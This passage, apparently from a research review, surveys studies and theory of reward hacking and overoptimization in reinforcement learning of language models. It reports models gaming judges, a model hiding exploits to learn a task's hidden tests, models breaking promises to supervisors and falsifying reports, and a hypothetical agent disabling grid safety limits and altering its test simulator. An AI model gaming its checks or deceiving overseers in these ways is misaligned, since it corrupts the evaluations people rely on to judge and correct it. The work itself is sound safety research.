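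Reinforcement learning can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether these two rates together predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They define a flaw's exposure as

exposure = responses per training step × share with the flaw × share of those the judge accepts.

The researchers used a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and several judges on mathematics problems. The policy rarely produced the flaws under study on its own, so they first fine-tuned it to produce each one at a chosen rate. With 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of them and passes the judge half the time has an exposure of about 2.6, which is the average number of flawed responses that pass per step.

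Policies exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw they exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, but in just six of those runs it was also the one the judge accepted most often. The time to onset was roughly inversely proportional to exposure, so doubling either how often the policy produced a flaw or how often the judge accepted it would roughly halve that time. The policy and the judge therefore both affected how soon exploitation began, but through the frequency of particular flaws rather than a general difference in ability.

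This also explains how a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, while the model it was built from was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original model in only one, because the more accurate judge accepted the relevant flaws much more often. Ordinary answers rarely contain those flaws, so a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers barely reflects how often it accepts them.

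Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. GRPO compares several answers to the same problem, so a flawed answer that passes gets the largest boost when few other answers pass. A more capable policy would find the same problems easier, which could delay exploitation and partly offset any greater skill at finding flaws in the judge.

As training continued, some policies switched to a second flaw, which the judge accepted more often than the first. So the policy's initial habits may strongly influence the onset, while the judge's worst weaknesses may have more influence on what happens later. That would fit Wang's finding that depth was more closely related to the judge than onset was, though the flaws in the two studies were very different.

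Onset can vary widely even when the policy and judge stay the same. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter policy a bonus for one irrelevant feature of its answers in each run. They tested four features, including particular words and self-praise, on each of two datasets. They define onset as the step at which the bonus has clearly raised the reward and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers. Onset occurred in six of the eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. Features that good answers already tended to contain became common sooner, because training on the real task also reinforced them.

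After onset, most features spread quickly, but one took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was small or large. The policy could produce this feature, a format, only 66% of the time even when asked to. Limited ability can therefore slow a policy's exploitation of a judge as well as make it worse at its task.

How well a judge ranks answers can also be a poor guide to the damage it does, because a judge that scores nearly every answer the same gives the policy little to learn from. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained policies to explain access-control decisions, a task in which a program can compute exactly which reasons matter. One flawed reward ranked explanations no better than chance, but the policy hardly changed because nearly every answer got full marks. A reward that ranked only about 21%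 of pairs wrongly did more damage, because the policy could raise its score by citing irrelevant reasons. Whether a reward was too generous helped predict the kind of failure, but the amount of damage varied between experimental setups.

### Weak and strong judges with rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from Scale AI, examines the peak in true quality more closely for open-ended questions. Each medical or science question had its own rubric, and the policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as satisfied. The judges were compared with a panel of three frontier models that took no part in the training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both fields.

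Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the judge had just started to credit and calculated the weighted share that all three panel members rejected. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, this share of wrong credits changed as follows:

| Field | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

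The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes as the weak one, such as crediting a criterion that an answer only partly met, but made about one-seventh as many. As training went on, mistakes became a larger share of the weak judge's new credits but not of the strong judge's.

The researchers also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with physician-written criteria. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it peaked at 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 when the experiment ended. The better judge therefore brought a later and higher peak, but there was only one run per judge, and the two judges differed in much more than size.

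The researchers trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters against the weak judge on the medical questions. For all three, wrong credits began at about 39% of new credits and rose by about 25 percentage points. The larger policies earned more credit from the panel, but their size didn't determine the order in which scores peaked, which was at steps 250, 200 and 400 respectively. The largest policy's run ended at step 400, so its score might have risen further. In the creative-writing experiments with a reasoning judge, by contrast, the largest policy peaked first.

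A strong judge can't correct a poor rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the answers of the final medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model's on 86% of questions, but without the rubric it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and little penalized errors or padding. Most of HealthBench's weight also rewards including things, so the flat score at the end of the strong-judge run may hide a loss of quality.

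The strong judge limited the damage. The panel's overall rating of the medical answers, made without the rubric on a seven-point scale, fell by 0.95 with the strong judge and by 2.26 with the weak one.

### Does a stronger judge change the onset, the depth or both?

The evidence that larger or stronger judges are fooled less is stronger than the evidence that they are fooled later. In Wang's experiments, the larger judge in each family had newly accepted fewer wrong answers by the plateau, and Scale AI's strong judge wrongly gave credit far less often throughout training. The evidence for a later onset comes mainly from the HealthBench scores, the DeepMind run with a weakened judge, and some of Wang's comparisons. Only Wang checked any of these delays in KL divergence as well as in training steps.

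Part of the delay in Wang's results may be a consequence of the lower plateau. Suppose a policy learns to fool two judges at the same speed, with h following the curve

h = H × (1 − e^(−t/20)),

where t is the training step and H is the plateau. If H is 0.82, as for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, h reaches 0.3 at about step 9. If H is 0.37, as for the 7-billion-parameter judge, it reaches 0.3 at about step 33. The second onset comes 3.7 times later even though both curves get halfway to their plateaus at step 14. Wang's actual onsets for these judges, steps 17 and 49, differ by a factor of only 2.8. A fairer test of whether a stronger judge slows the process would compare how long each run takes to reach half its own plateau.

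## Theory: whether a better proxy delays the decline or removes it

In most of the experiments, reward peaked later with a better proxy, but few runs went far enough past the peak to show whether a better proxy can also remove the decline. In a mathematical model, researchers can choose the kind of error the proxy makes and calculate what happens at any amount of optimization. These models suggest that a proxy's average accuracy matters less than the true quality of the answers it scores highest.

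Under best-of-n, whether true quality eventually declines depends on how it varies with proxy score across the starting policy's possible answers. Let q(u) be the average true quality of answers at percentile u of proxy score, where u runs from 0 to 1. The expected quality of the selected answer is then the average of q(u) with weights n × u^(n−1). At n = 1 every percentile counts equally, but at n = 1,000 the top 0.1% of answers has 63% of the weight. As n grows, expected quality therefore keeps rising if q(u) rises all the way to the top, but eventually falls if q(u) drops far enough near the top, however accurate the proxy is elsewhere.

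Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to one prompt to build a case where the proxy matched the true reward except among the answers it scored highest. Among those, a higher score meant lower quality. As best-of-n drew more samples, true reward rose and then fell. Even when the error affected only the top 5% of answers, a gentler selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples onward.

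### Random noise

The simplest error is noise that has nothing to do with quality. Gao and colleagues proved what happens if the proxy score s is the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, and both follow normal distributions. The expected gold reward of an answer with score s is

E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The last factor is the slope, the gold reward that comes with each extra point of proxy score. The table gives it for a gold reward with mean 0 and variance 1, and noise with mean 0.

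| Noise variance | Slope | Proxy score at n = 1,000 | Gold reward at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The better proxy gives a lower proxy score and a higher gold reward, because selection picks up less random error. With either proxy, gold reward rises linearly with the proxy score, so there is no peak for a better proxy to delay. The gap between proxy score and gold reward still grows without limit in both cases.

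Noise that is correlated with quality doesn't produce a peak either, if everything is normally distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let the error have covariance c with the goal. If the goal has variance a and the error has variance b, the slope becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error. With a large error that tends to favor bad answers (a = 1, b = 4, c = −1.5), the slope is −0.25, and quality falls from the outset rather than rising first.

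Majka and El-Mhamdi also found that the correlation between proxy and goal among the selected answers shrinks toward zero as selection gets stricter, even as quality keeps rising. A proxy that can barely rank the best answers against one another may therefore still be safe to optimize.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Large errors are much more common in some distributions than in the normal one. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Financial returns are a standard example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a proxy score that is the sum of true quality and an error, and proved two contrasting results:

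- If the error is heavy-tailed and quality is not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with true quality no better than at the start.
- If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit (assuming that quality has no upper limit of its own).

The proof of the first result uses a policy that behaves almost exactly as before but occasionally gives an answer with an enormous score. If a fraction 1/t of its answers score above t, the average score rises by at least about 1, whatever the value of t. The next table shows the KL cost for two invented tails.

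| Score threshold t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL if the original chance was 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the original chance was e^−t (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

The KL divergence is roughly the answers' new frequency multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which it increased. With the heavy tail, that logarithm grows slowly and the new frequency shrinks quickly, so the KL divergence approaches zero. A limit on KL divergence therefore can't rule out such a policy. With the light tail, the logarithm grows as fast as the new frequency shrinks, and the KL divergence stays near 1 nat.

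The theorem shows that these policies exist, but training might never produce one. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, the proxy score and the KL divergence would more likely grow together, and quality might then rise too.

They also analyzed a simpler kind of optimization, in which a policy keeps only answers whose scores exceed a rising threshold. If the error is independent of quality and its tail is heavy enough, average quality rises, peaks and eventually returns to its starting level. It can't fall below that level, because a good answer always needs less luck than a bad one to pass the threshold. Making every error ten times smaller leaves the tail heavy, so the better proxy only postpones the return. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the tail of the error determines whether overoptimizing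 a measure is useless or harmful.

Kwa and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter reward model called Starling and a 1.4-billion-parameter one based on Pythia to find out which kind of tail real reward models have. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 random strings. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

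The researchers also used a search algorithm to look for strings that Starling scored unusually highly. The best one was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats, while raising the average score by only about 0.026 points. The theorem requires far higher scores at far lower divergence. A stronger search might still find such strings, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed.

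### Errors that depend on quality

Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, which is puzzling if reward models have light-tailed errors and such errors are harmless when independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors are not independent of quality, because answers that the proxy greatly overrates also tend to have features that people dislike.

The assumption that the proxy's errors are independent of quality is hard to drop. In one of their examples, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but for mediocre answers, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds normal noise with mean 0 and variance 4. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores go mostly to mediocre answers that happened to receive large positive noise.

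In a worked calculation with a rising threshold, average quality peaks at 0.74 after about 1 nat and falls to 0.31 by 3.5 nats. Its eventual limit works out to 1, not the 0 that Kwa and colleagues give, because the better mediocre answers need less luck to reach an extreme score. Improving the proxy by halving the spread of its noise raises the peak to 1.5 and delays it to about 6 nats, but quality still falls afterward.

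Majka and El-Mhamdi studied a harsher case, in which the error is heavy-tailed and the largest errors go to the worst answers. Optimization then drives quality to its minimum. Quality falls faster when the tail is lighter, so a lighter tail doesn't always make a proxy safer. Doubling the score threshold eventually divides quality by 4 with one tail and by 16 with a lighter one. In this model, a very large error is a sign of a very bad answer, and it is a stronger sign when the tail is lighter.

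### Rare answers with top scores

In a simple example of pure delay, a proxy ranks almost all answers perfectly but gives its highest score to a small share e of answers, all of them bad. Best-of-n selects a bad answer whenever it draws one, and the chance of drawing at least one reaches 63% at about n = 1/e. Let ordinary answers vary in quality with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the bad ones have quality −2.

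| n | KL (nats) | Quality if 1 in 1,000 answers is bad | Quality if 1 in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | −0.1 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

Making the bad answers ten times rarer moves the drop from about 5.9 to 8.2 nats, but quality still ends at −2. The peak is higher (2.8 instead of 2.1) only because quality rises over a longer range of KL. The drop is just as abrupt, since the chance of avoiding a bad answer falls from 90% to 10% over about 3 nats whatever the value of e. The decline therefore shifts to higher KL without getting wider, whereas under the 2022 formulas the whole curve stretches.

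*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible answers.

| Answer | Original probability | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Proxy score and quality are positively correlated under the starting policy, because C is so rare. Under best-of-n, average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.84 at n = 4, then falls to 0.58 by n = 50 and eventually to 0.4.

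Making C ten times rarer in this setup only delays the decline, but lowering C's score by 0.03 removes it. C then scores below A, so quality climbs to 0.9 and never falls. Such a small correction is enough because a fully optimized policy depends only on which answer scores highest. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several answers have nearly equal rewards, a small change in reward can make the optimal policy jump. Adding a bonus for varied answers (entropy regularization) makes the change gradual, but the policy then gives the best answer less often.

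### Choosing n and selecting cautiously

Developers rarely know which answers a proxy overrates, but they may be able to estimate its average error. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out what this implies for best-of-n. They compare the selected answer with one from an ideal policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall in true reward is at most about

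C/n + √(n × ε²).

Here ε² is the proxy's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and C measures coverage, or how rarely the starting policy gives the ideal policy's answers. If the ideal policy always answers correctly and the starting policy does so 1% of the time, C is 100. As the number of samples increases, the first term shrinks because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second term grows because they are also more likely to include an answer that the proxy scores too highly.

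The two terms balance at about n = (C/ε)^(2/3). Cutting the mean squared error to a tenth roughly doubles this n, which adds less than 1 nat, and roughly halves the shortfall. In the rare-error illustration, the best n grows about sevenfold, from 80 to 600. The formula is more conservative because it covers the worst arrangement of errors with a given average size. If no ideal answer is much rarer than the others, Huang and colleagues obtain a different rule, in which the best n depends almost entirely on coverage, so a better proxy reduces the shortfall but hardly changes how many samples to draw.

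They also proved that the second term is unavoidable for best-of-n in the worst case. Their construction uses rare answers that the proxy overrates and that appear only when n is large. Reducing the average error therefore can't guarantee that the decline disappears.

Changing the selection method can remove the decline. Huang and colleagues propose a method that raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, and gives no weight to answers below the cutoff. With rewards between 0 and 1, no answer can become more than about 1/b times as probable as before, where b is a caution setting. If b is 0.05, that factor is about 20, so bad answers that were originally 1 in 1,000 can become at most about 2% of the new answers. Drawing more samples doesn't raise this 2% limit. A better proxy that made the bad answers ten times rarer would lower it to 0.2%, so with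 this method a better proxy reduces the damage instead of postponing it.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the GSM8K word problems with four reward models and a small policy, Phi-3-Mini. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with the policy's ordinary answers.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-n with n = 8,192 | Cautious selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
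| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Caution clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two largest. The researchers reported results for the best caution setting they tried, which slightly favors their method. The four reward models also come from different projects, so the improvement down the table can't be attributed to size alone.

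In the first row, best-of-n did worse than choosing at random. This could not have happened if OASST's errors had been independent of whether an answer was correct, even if those errors were heavy-tailed. The reward model must have systematically favored some wrong answers, as Kwa and colleagues' explanation requires.

### Capable agents with fixed objectives

An answer that the proxy overrates does limited harm if it is only poor. But in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues consider agents that can bring about outcomes far worse than doing nothing. In one example, a coding agent runs software for an energy grid, and its proxy rewards fewer outages and success in simulated safety tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so a capable agent relaxes the safety limits that trigger them and then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

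Marklund and colleagues calculate how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy needs before a fully capable agent can safely maximize it. The minimum is

D / p bits.

D depends on how far the outcome of a randomly chosen goal would fall below the designer's safety threshold. It roughly reflects the information needed to identify one safe outcome. The other quantity, p, is the probability that a capable agent could achieve the most achievable outcome if it aimed for it. The proxy has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes because any one of them may be impossible.

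Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and a random goal yields about 0.001. D is then about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. A preference comparison supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons, or at least 4 billion if p is one in a billion.

Below this minimum, a better proxy can't make unlimited optimization safe. Under mild conditions, though, any amount of information, however small, is enough for some proxy with a strong enough KL penalty to do better than an uninformed policy. Quality can therefore rise at first even though full optimization would be catastrophic. The theorems don't establish where quality peaks or how far extra information moves the peak.

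The size of the minimum depends heavily on p. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. In a second version, outcomes form groups of equal value, and p becomes the chance of achieving any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p would stay tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. But if a broad group such as "the grid keeps running normally" were achievable half the time, the minimum in the illustration would be 8 bits, and the theorem would pose almost no obstacle to a safe proxy. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on whether safe outcomes form such broad, achievable groups, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

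### Signatures in the gold reward curve

Each model predicts a different change when a better proxy replaces a worse one.

| Kind of error | Gold reward as optimization increases | Effect of a better proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Independent normal noise | Rises without a peak | Steeper rise |
| Independent heavy-tailed noise | Rises, then returns to its starting level | Later peak, same final level |
| Light-tailed noise on mediocre answers only | Rises, falls, then rises again | Later and higher peak before the fall |
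| Rare bad answers with top scores | Rises, then drops within a few nats | Later drop if they become rarer, shallower drop if they become less bad, no drop if they lose their top scores |
| Rare bad answers under cautious selection | Levels off | Higher final level |
| Too little information for a capable agent | Can rise, but ends in catastrophe | No removal until the information exceeds the minimum |

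The final level of the gold reward is the most informative part of the curve. Under best-of-n, a final level below the starting level rules out independent errors of any kind. To measure it, the runs must go well past both peaks. KL divergence is a safer axis than training steps, because reward errors can slow training even when they leave the ranking of policies unchanged, as *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out.

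The width of the decline also helps to distinguish the models. If a better proxy delays the drop without widening it, rare bad answers are a likely cause. If the decline widens in proportion to the onset, the curve is stretching as the 2022 formulas predict. But a real proxy probably overrates many kinds of answer, some much rarer than others, and the separate drops could blend into one gradual decline.

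For best-of-n, researchers could look for the cause without training any policies. They would draw answers from the starting policy, score them with the gold model and with proxies of several sizes, and plot average gold reward against each proxy's percentiles. If the dip near the top moves closer to the 100th percentile as proxies grow, larger proxies are delaying the decline, and if the dip gets shallower, they are making it smaller. The sample must be large because an error that affects 1 answer in 10,000 would appear only about six times among 60,000.

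## What the results imply for stronger optimizers

Developers want to know how a reward model will hold up when a stronger system optimizes against it. An optimizer can be stronger in three ways:

- It can have a larger budget, so that the same method moves the same policy further from its starting point.
- It can train a larger policy, which usually starts out more capable.
- It can search more efficiently, reaching a given proxy score with less KL divergence.

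Almost all of the experiments varied the optimization budget, because a gold reward curve shows what happens as that budget grows. Far fewer varied the size of the policy. Gao and colleagues made the main comparison at equal KL, using policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b is about twenty times the size of the larger policy, and the companies behind the leading closed models don't publish their sizes. Hou and colleagues trained policies of up to 200 billion parameters, but they measured benchmark gains, not the KL at which quality peaked.

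None of the size studies deliberately varied how efficiently the optimizer searched. The closest evidence is the 2022 comparison between best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

### How efficient a search can be

At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, no optimizer can earn a higher average proxy score than exponential tilting, the ideal policy that Korbak and colleagues described. If the proxy scores of the starting policy's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation s, Aouad and colleagues' square-root limit also applies to them, and the largest possible gain at K nats is s√(2K).

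Best-of-n is already close to this limit. With 1,000 samples it uses 5.9 nats, for which the limit is 3.44s. The best of 1,000 normal draws scores 3.24s above average, which is 94% of the limit, so a better search method could improve on it only slightly.

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same proxy score, so its efficiency could improve a lot. Because gold reward tracks proxy score similarly under both methods, a more efficient reinforcement learning algorithm might reach the peak in gold reward after far fewer nats. For example, if quality peaks at 50 nats with today's algorithm, it might peak at 20 with a better one, even with the same proxy and policy. The proxy score would probably give a better warning than KL, but only a rough one, since the two methods' curves of gold reward against proxy score didn't match exactly.

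Average KL can also stay low when a policy changes a lot on a few prompts. For example, a policy might behave as before on 99% of prompts but, on the other 1%, always give an answer that the initial policy gave once in a million samples. The KL divergence would be 13.8 nats on those prompts but only 0.14 nats on average.

### Can reward models keep up?

One reason for optimism is that reward models can grow along with policies, and larger proxies have usually allowed more optimization. But Coste and colleagues point out that a larger proxy isn't always feasible, because developers generally build proxies from extensively pretrained language models. If a developer already uses its largest pretrained model for the policy, the proxy can match the policy's size but not exceed it. Most of the evidence that larger proxies help comes from experiments that kept the policy fixed. When Zhou enlarged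 the policy and the judge together, the judge ended up accepting about as many wrong answers as before.

More preference data also helps, but under Aouad and colleagues' rule, ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 nats to the useful KL budget. Under best-of-n, 2.3 more nats allows ten times as many samples. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grows much faster, so going from 10 nats to 12.3 takes only about 11% more steps. If the rule also holds there, which nobody has tested, a developer would need ten times the data to support those extra steps.

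The finding that policy size hardly affects the onset is encouraging, but neither it nor a good result below the onset rules out a sudden drop like the one Pan and colleagues saw with hand-written rewards. If 1 in 10,000 answers is bad but gets the proxy's top score, best-of-n with 1,000 samples will usually miss it and the proxy will look excellent, though a stronger optimizer could find it.

These worries matter less to a developer who stays within the tested range, but they become serious when competition or a new algorithm pushes optimization beyond it. The usual remedy is to collect new feedback and retrain the proxy.

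### What retraining should add

The formula that Gao and colleagues derived for repeated retraining rests on two assumptions: α and β stay the same in every round, and the distances covered in each round add up. If k equal rounds cover a total distance d, each one contributes

(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)).

Together, the k rounds yield βd log k more gold reward than a single round over the same distance.

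With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, a single round that covers d = 10, or 100 nats, raises gold reward by 4.2. Four rounds of 2.5 each raise it by 7.7, so retraining adds 3.5. Over a fixed total distance, each extra round helps less. The second adds 1.7, the third 1.0 and the fourth 0.7.

The benefit of retraining doesn't depend on α. If α reflects losses to random noise in the proxy's scores, as Gao and colleagues suggested, retraining won't recover those losses.

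The assumption about distances is strong. It implies that four rounds of 6.25 nats each take the policy 100 nats from its starting point. Gao and colleagues based it on how KL grows within one continuous run. If each new proxy pushed the policy in an unrelated direction, the total would be closer to 25 nats.

### Four rounds in practice

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated retraining of the proxy reward model in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They used a policy of 410 million parameters, proxies of 70 million or 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained a new proxy and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for most methods.

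The best method trained each proxy on all the comparisons collected so far and restarted the policy from its original weights every round. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained with every method.

Both fresher data and more data seem to have helped. Proxies trained only on the latest 1,000 instructions also prevented the collapse, even though they had no more data than the first-round proxy. Pooling all the data worked even better, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

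The 2022 formula assumes that each round continues from the previous policy, and this method did worst. The policies overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third or fourth. When the data was combined in the same way but policies restarted from the original weights, they improved every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure partly to the long optimization, which had made the policies' answers less varied. Starting each round from a blend of the old and new weights brought steady improvement on average but couldn't recover badly overoptimized runs.

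Fresh feedback therefore made the proxy more robust, but the distances covered in successive rounds didn't add up to a larger gain, as the formula requires them to. When the policy restarts, it has to cover the whole distance again. The formula might do better if each round stopped before its peak, since a policy that has overoptimized has trouble recovering. Larger proxies could also make it safer to continue rather than restart, since blending the weights worked noticeably better with the 160-million-parameter proxy.

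The study provides little evidence about large policies. Wolf and colleagues chose a small policy partly because Gao and colleagues had found that policy size didn't affect the shape of the curve.

### Policies that model their grader

Gao and colleagues warned that their scaling laws may break down abruptly once a policy "actively manipulates the proxy". They didn't expect their own models to be capable of this.

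A policy can deliberately manipulate a proxy only if it has some idea of what the proxy rewards. Otherwise, it must produce an overrated answer by chance before training can reinforce it. The KL divergence needed to make an answer common depends on how rare it was initially, not on how the policy found it. But a policy that has some idea of what the proxy rewards may give overrated answers more often before training. If a weak policy gives answers aimed at the proxy once in 10,000 times, it must move 9.2 nats to give them always. A stronger policy that already gives them once in 100 times must move only 4.6 nats.

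In the 2022 experiments, answers that the proxy overrated were probably about equally rare for both policy sizes. That may not hold for models that think about how someone will grade their work, so such a model could overoptimize at a much lower KL than a simpler policy trained against the same proxy.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent setup.

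### Reward-seeking during reinforcement learning

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI wanted to know whether reinforcement learning itself makes a model more reward-seeking, meaning that its behavior depends more on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that serves its grader behaves the same as one that serves its users whenever the grader rewards what users want.

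The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by training two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, with about 4,600 documents for each belief. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. If the first copy used comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap would be 70 percentage points in the grader's favor. The gap would be negative if the model sided with users.

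Putting the beliefs into training documents instead of the prompt made the model less likely to recognize a test. Describing two opposing preferences was also important, because a model that read only about the grader's preference might assume that users wanted the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three choices of coding style, two opposite sets of beliefs, and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law.

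Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoints in every pairing that included the grader. The gaps in the other pairings changed comparatively little, so the models weren't simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on simple Python problems but weaker and less consistent on longer agentic programming tasks.

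Another experiment replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
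| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave similar results. The early checkpoint is harder to interpret because both sets of documents reduced its promise-breaking well below the usual rate, perhaps by drawing attention to honesty.

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models with known tendencies. One was a version of gpt-oss-120b that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack. Its average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The method was less reliable for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers think this model had learned its role poorly.

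The main implication for overoptimization is that a larger budget can also change what kind of optimizer the policy is. The 2022 formulas describe a whole run with one pair of coefficients. If a policy becomes reward-seeking partway through, the early part of the run may not predict the rest well. But Højmark and colleagues didn't measure KL divergence or track gold reward against a proxy, so their results don't show whether reward-seeking makes gold reward peak earlier.

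### No effect in Olmo 3

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a course project that tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Reward-seeking did not increase after this training.

The two training runs differ in too many ways to identify what caused the contrast. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO before reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's run may have been much longer or used tasks with more obvious graders. The failed replication is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks always makes a model noticeably more reward-seeking, but weaker evidence about the largest training runs.

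The same training did make Olmo more likely to remark that it might be in an evaluation. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* reports that about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled how often the 32-billion-parameter model did so. But a model that notices a test isn't necessarily trying to please the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the o3 study on OpenAI's alignment blog, points out that a model may reason about oversight and then ignore what the grader wants or even act against it.

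Attention to the grader may also do little harm. In the comments on the researchers' post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suppressed the models' internal representations associated with awareness of a grader. This lowered reward in training environments but mostly changed style and presentation, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behavior.

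### What a test with a weaker optimizer can show

A developer learns more from a failed test than from a successful one. If gold reward already falls under a weak optimizer, a larger budget for the same method will usually push the policy further past the peak. But if gold reward is still rising when the test ends, the peak could be just beyond the tested range or far past it.

A developer can still get a limited guarantee by inspecting the starting policy's answers. If people check 3,000 random answers for one kind of serious mistake and find none, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the policy's answers contain it. The KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy limits how common such answers can become after optimization.

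| Share of answers with the mistake after optimization | Minimum KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
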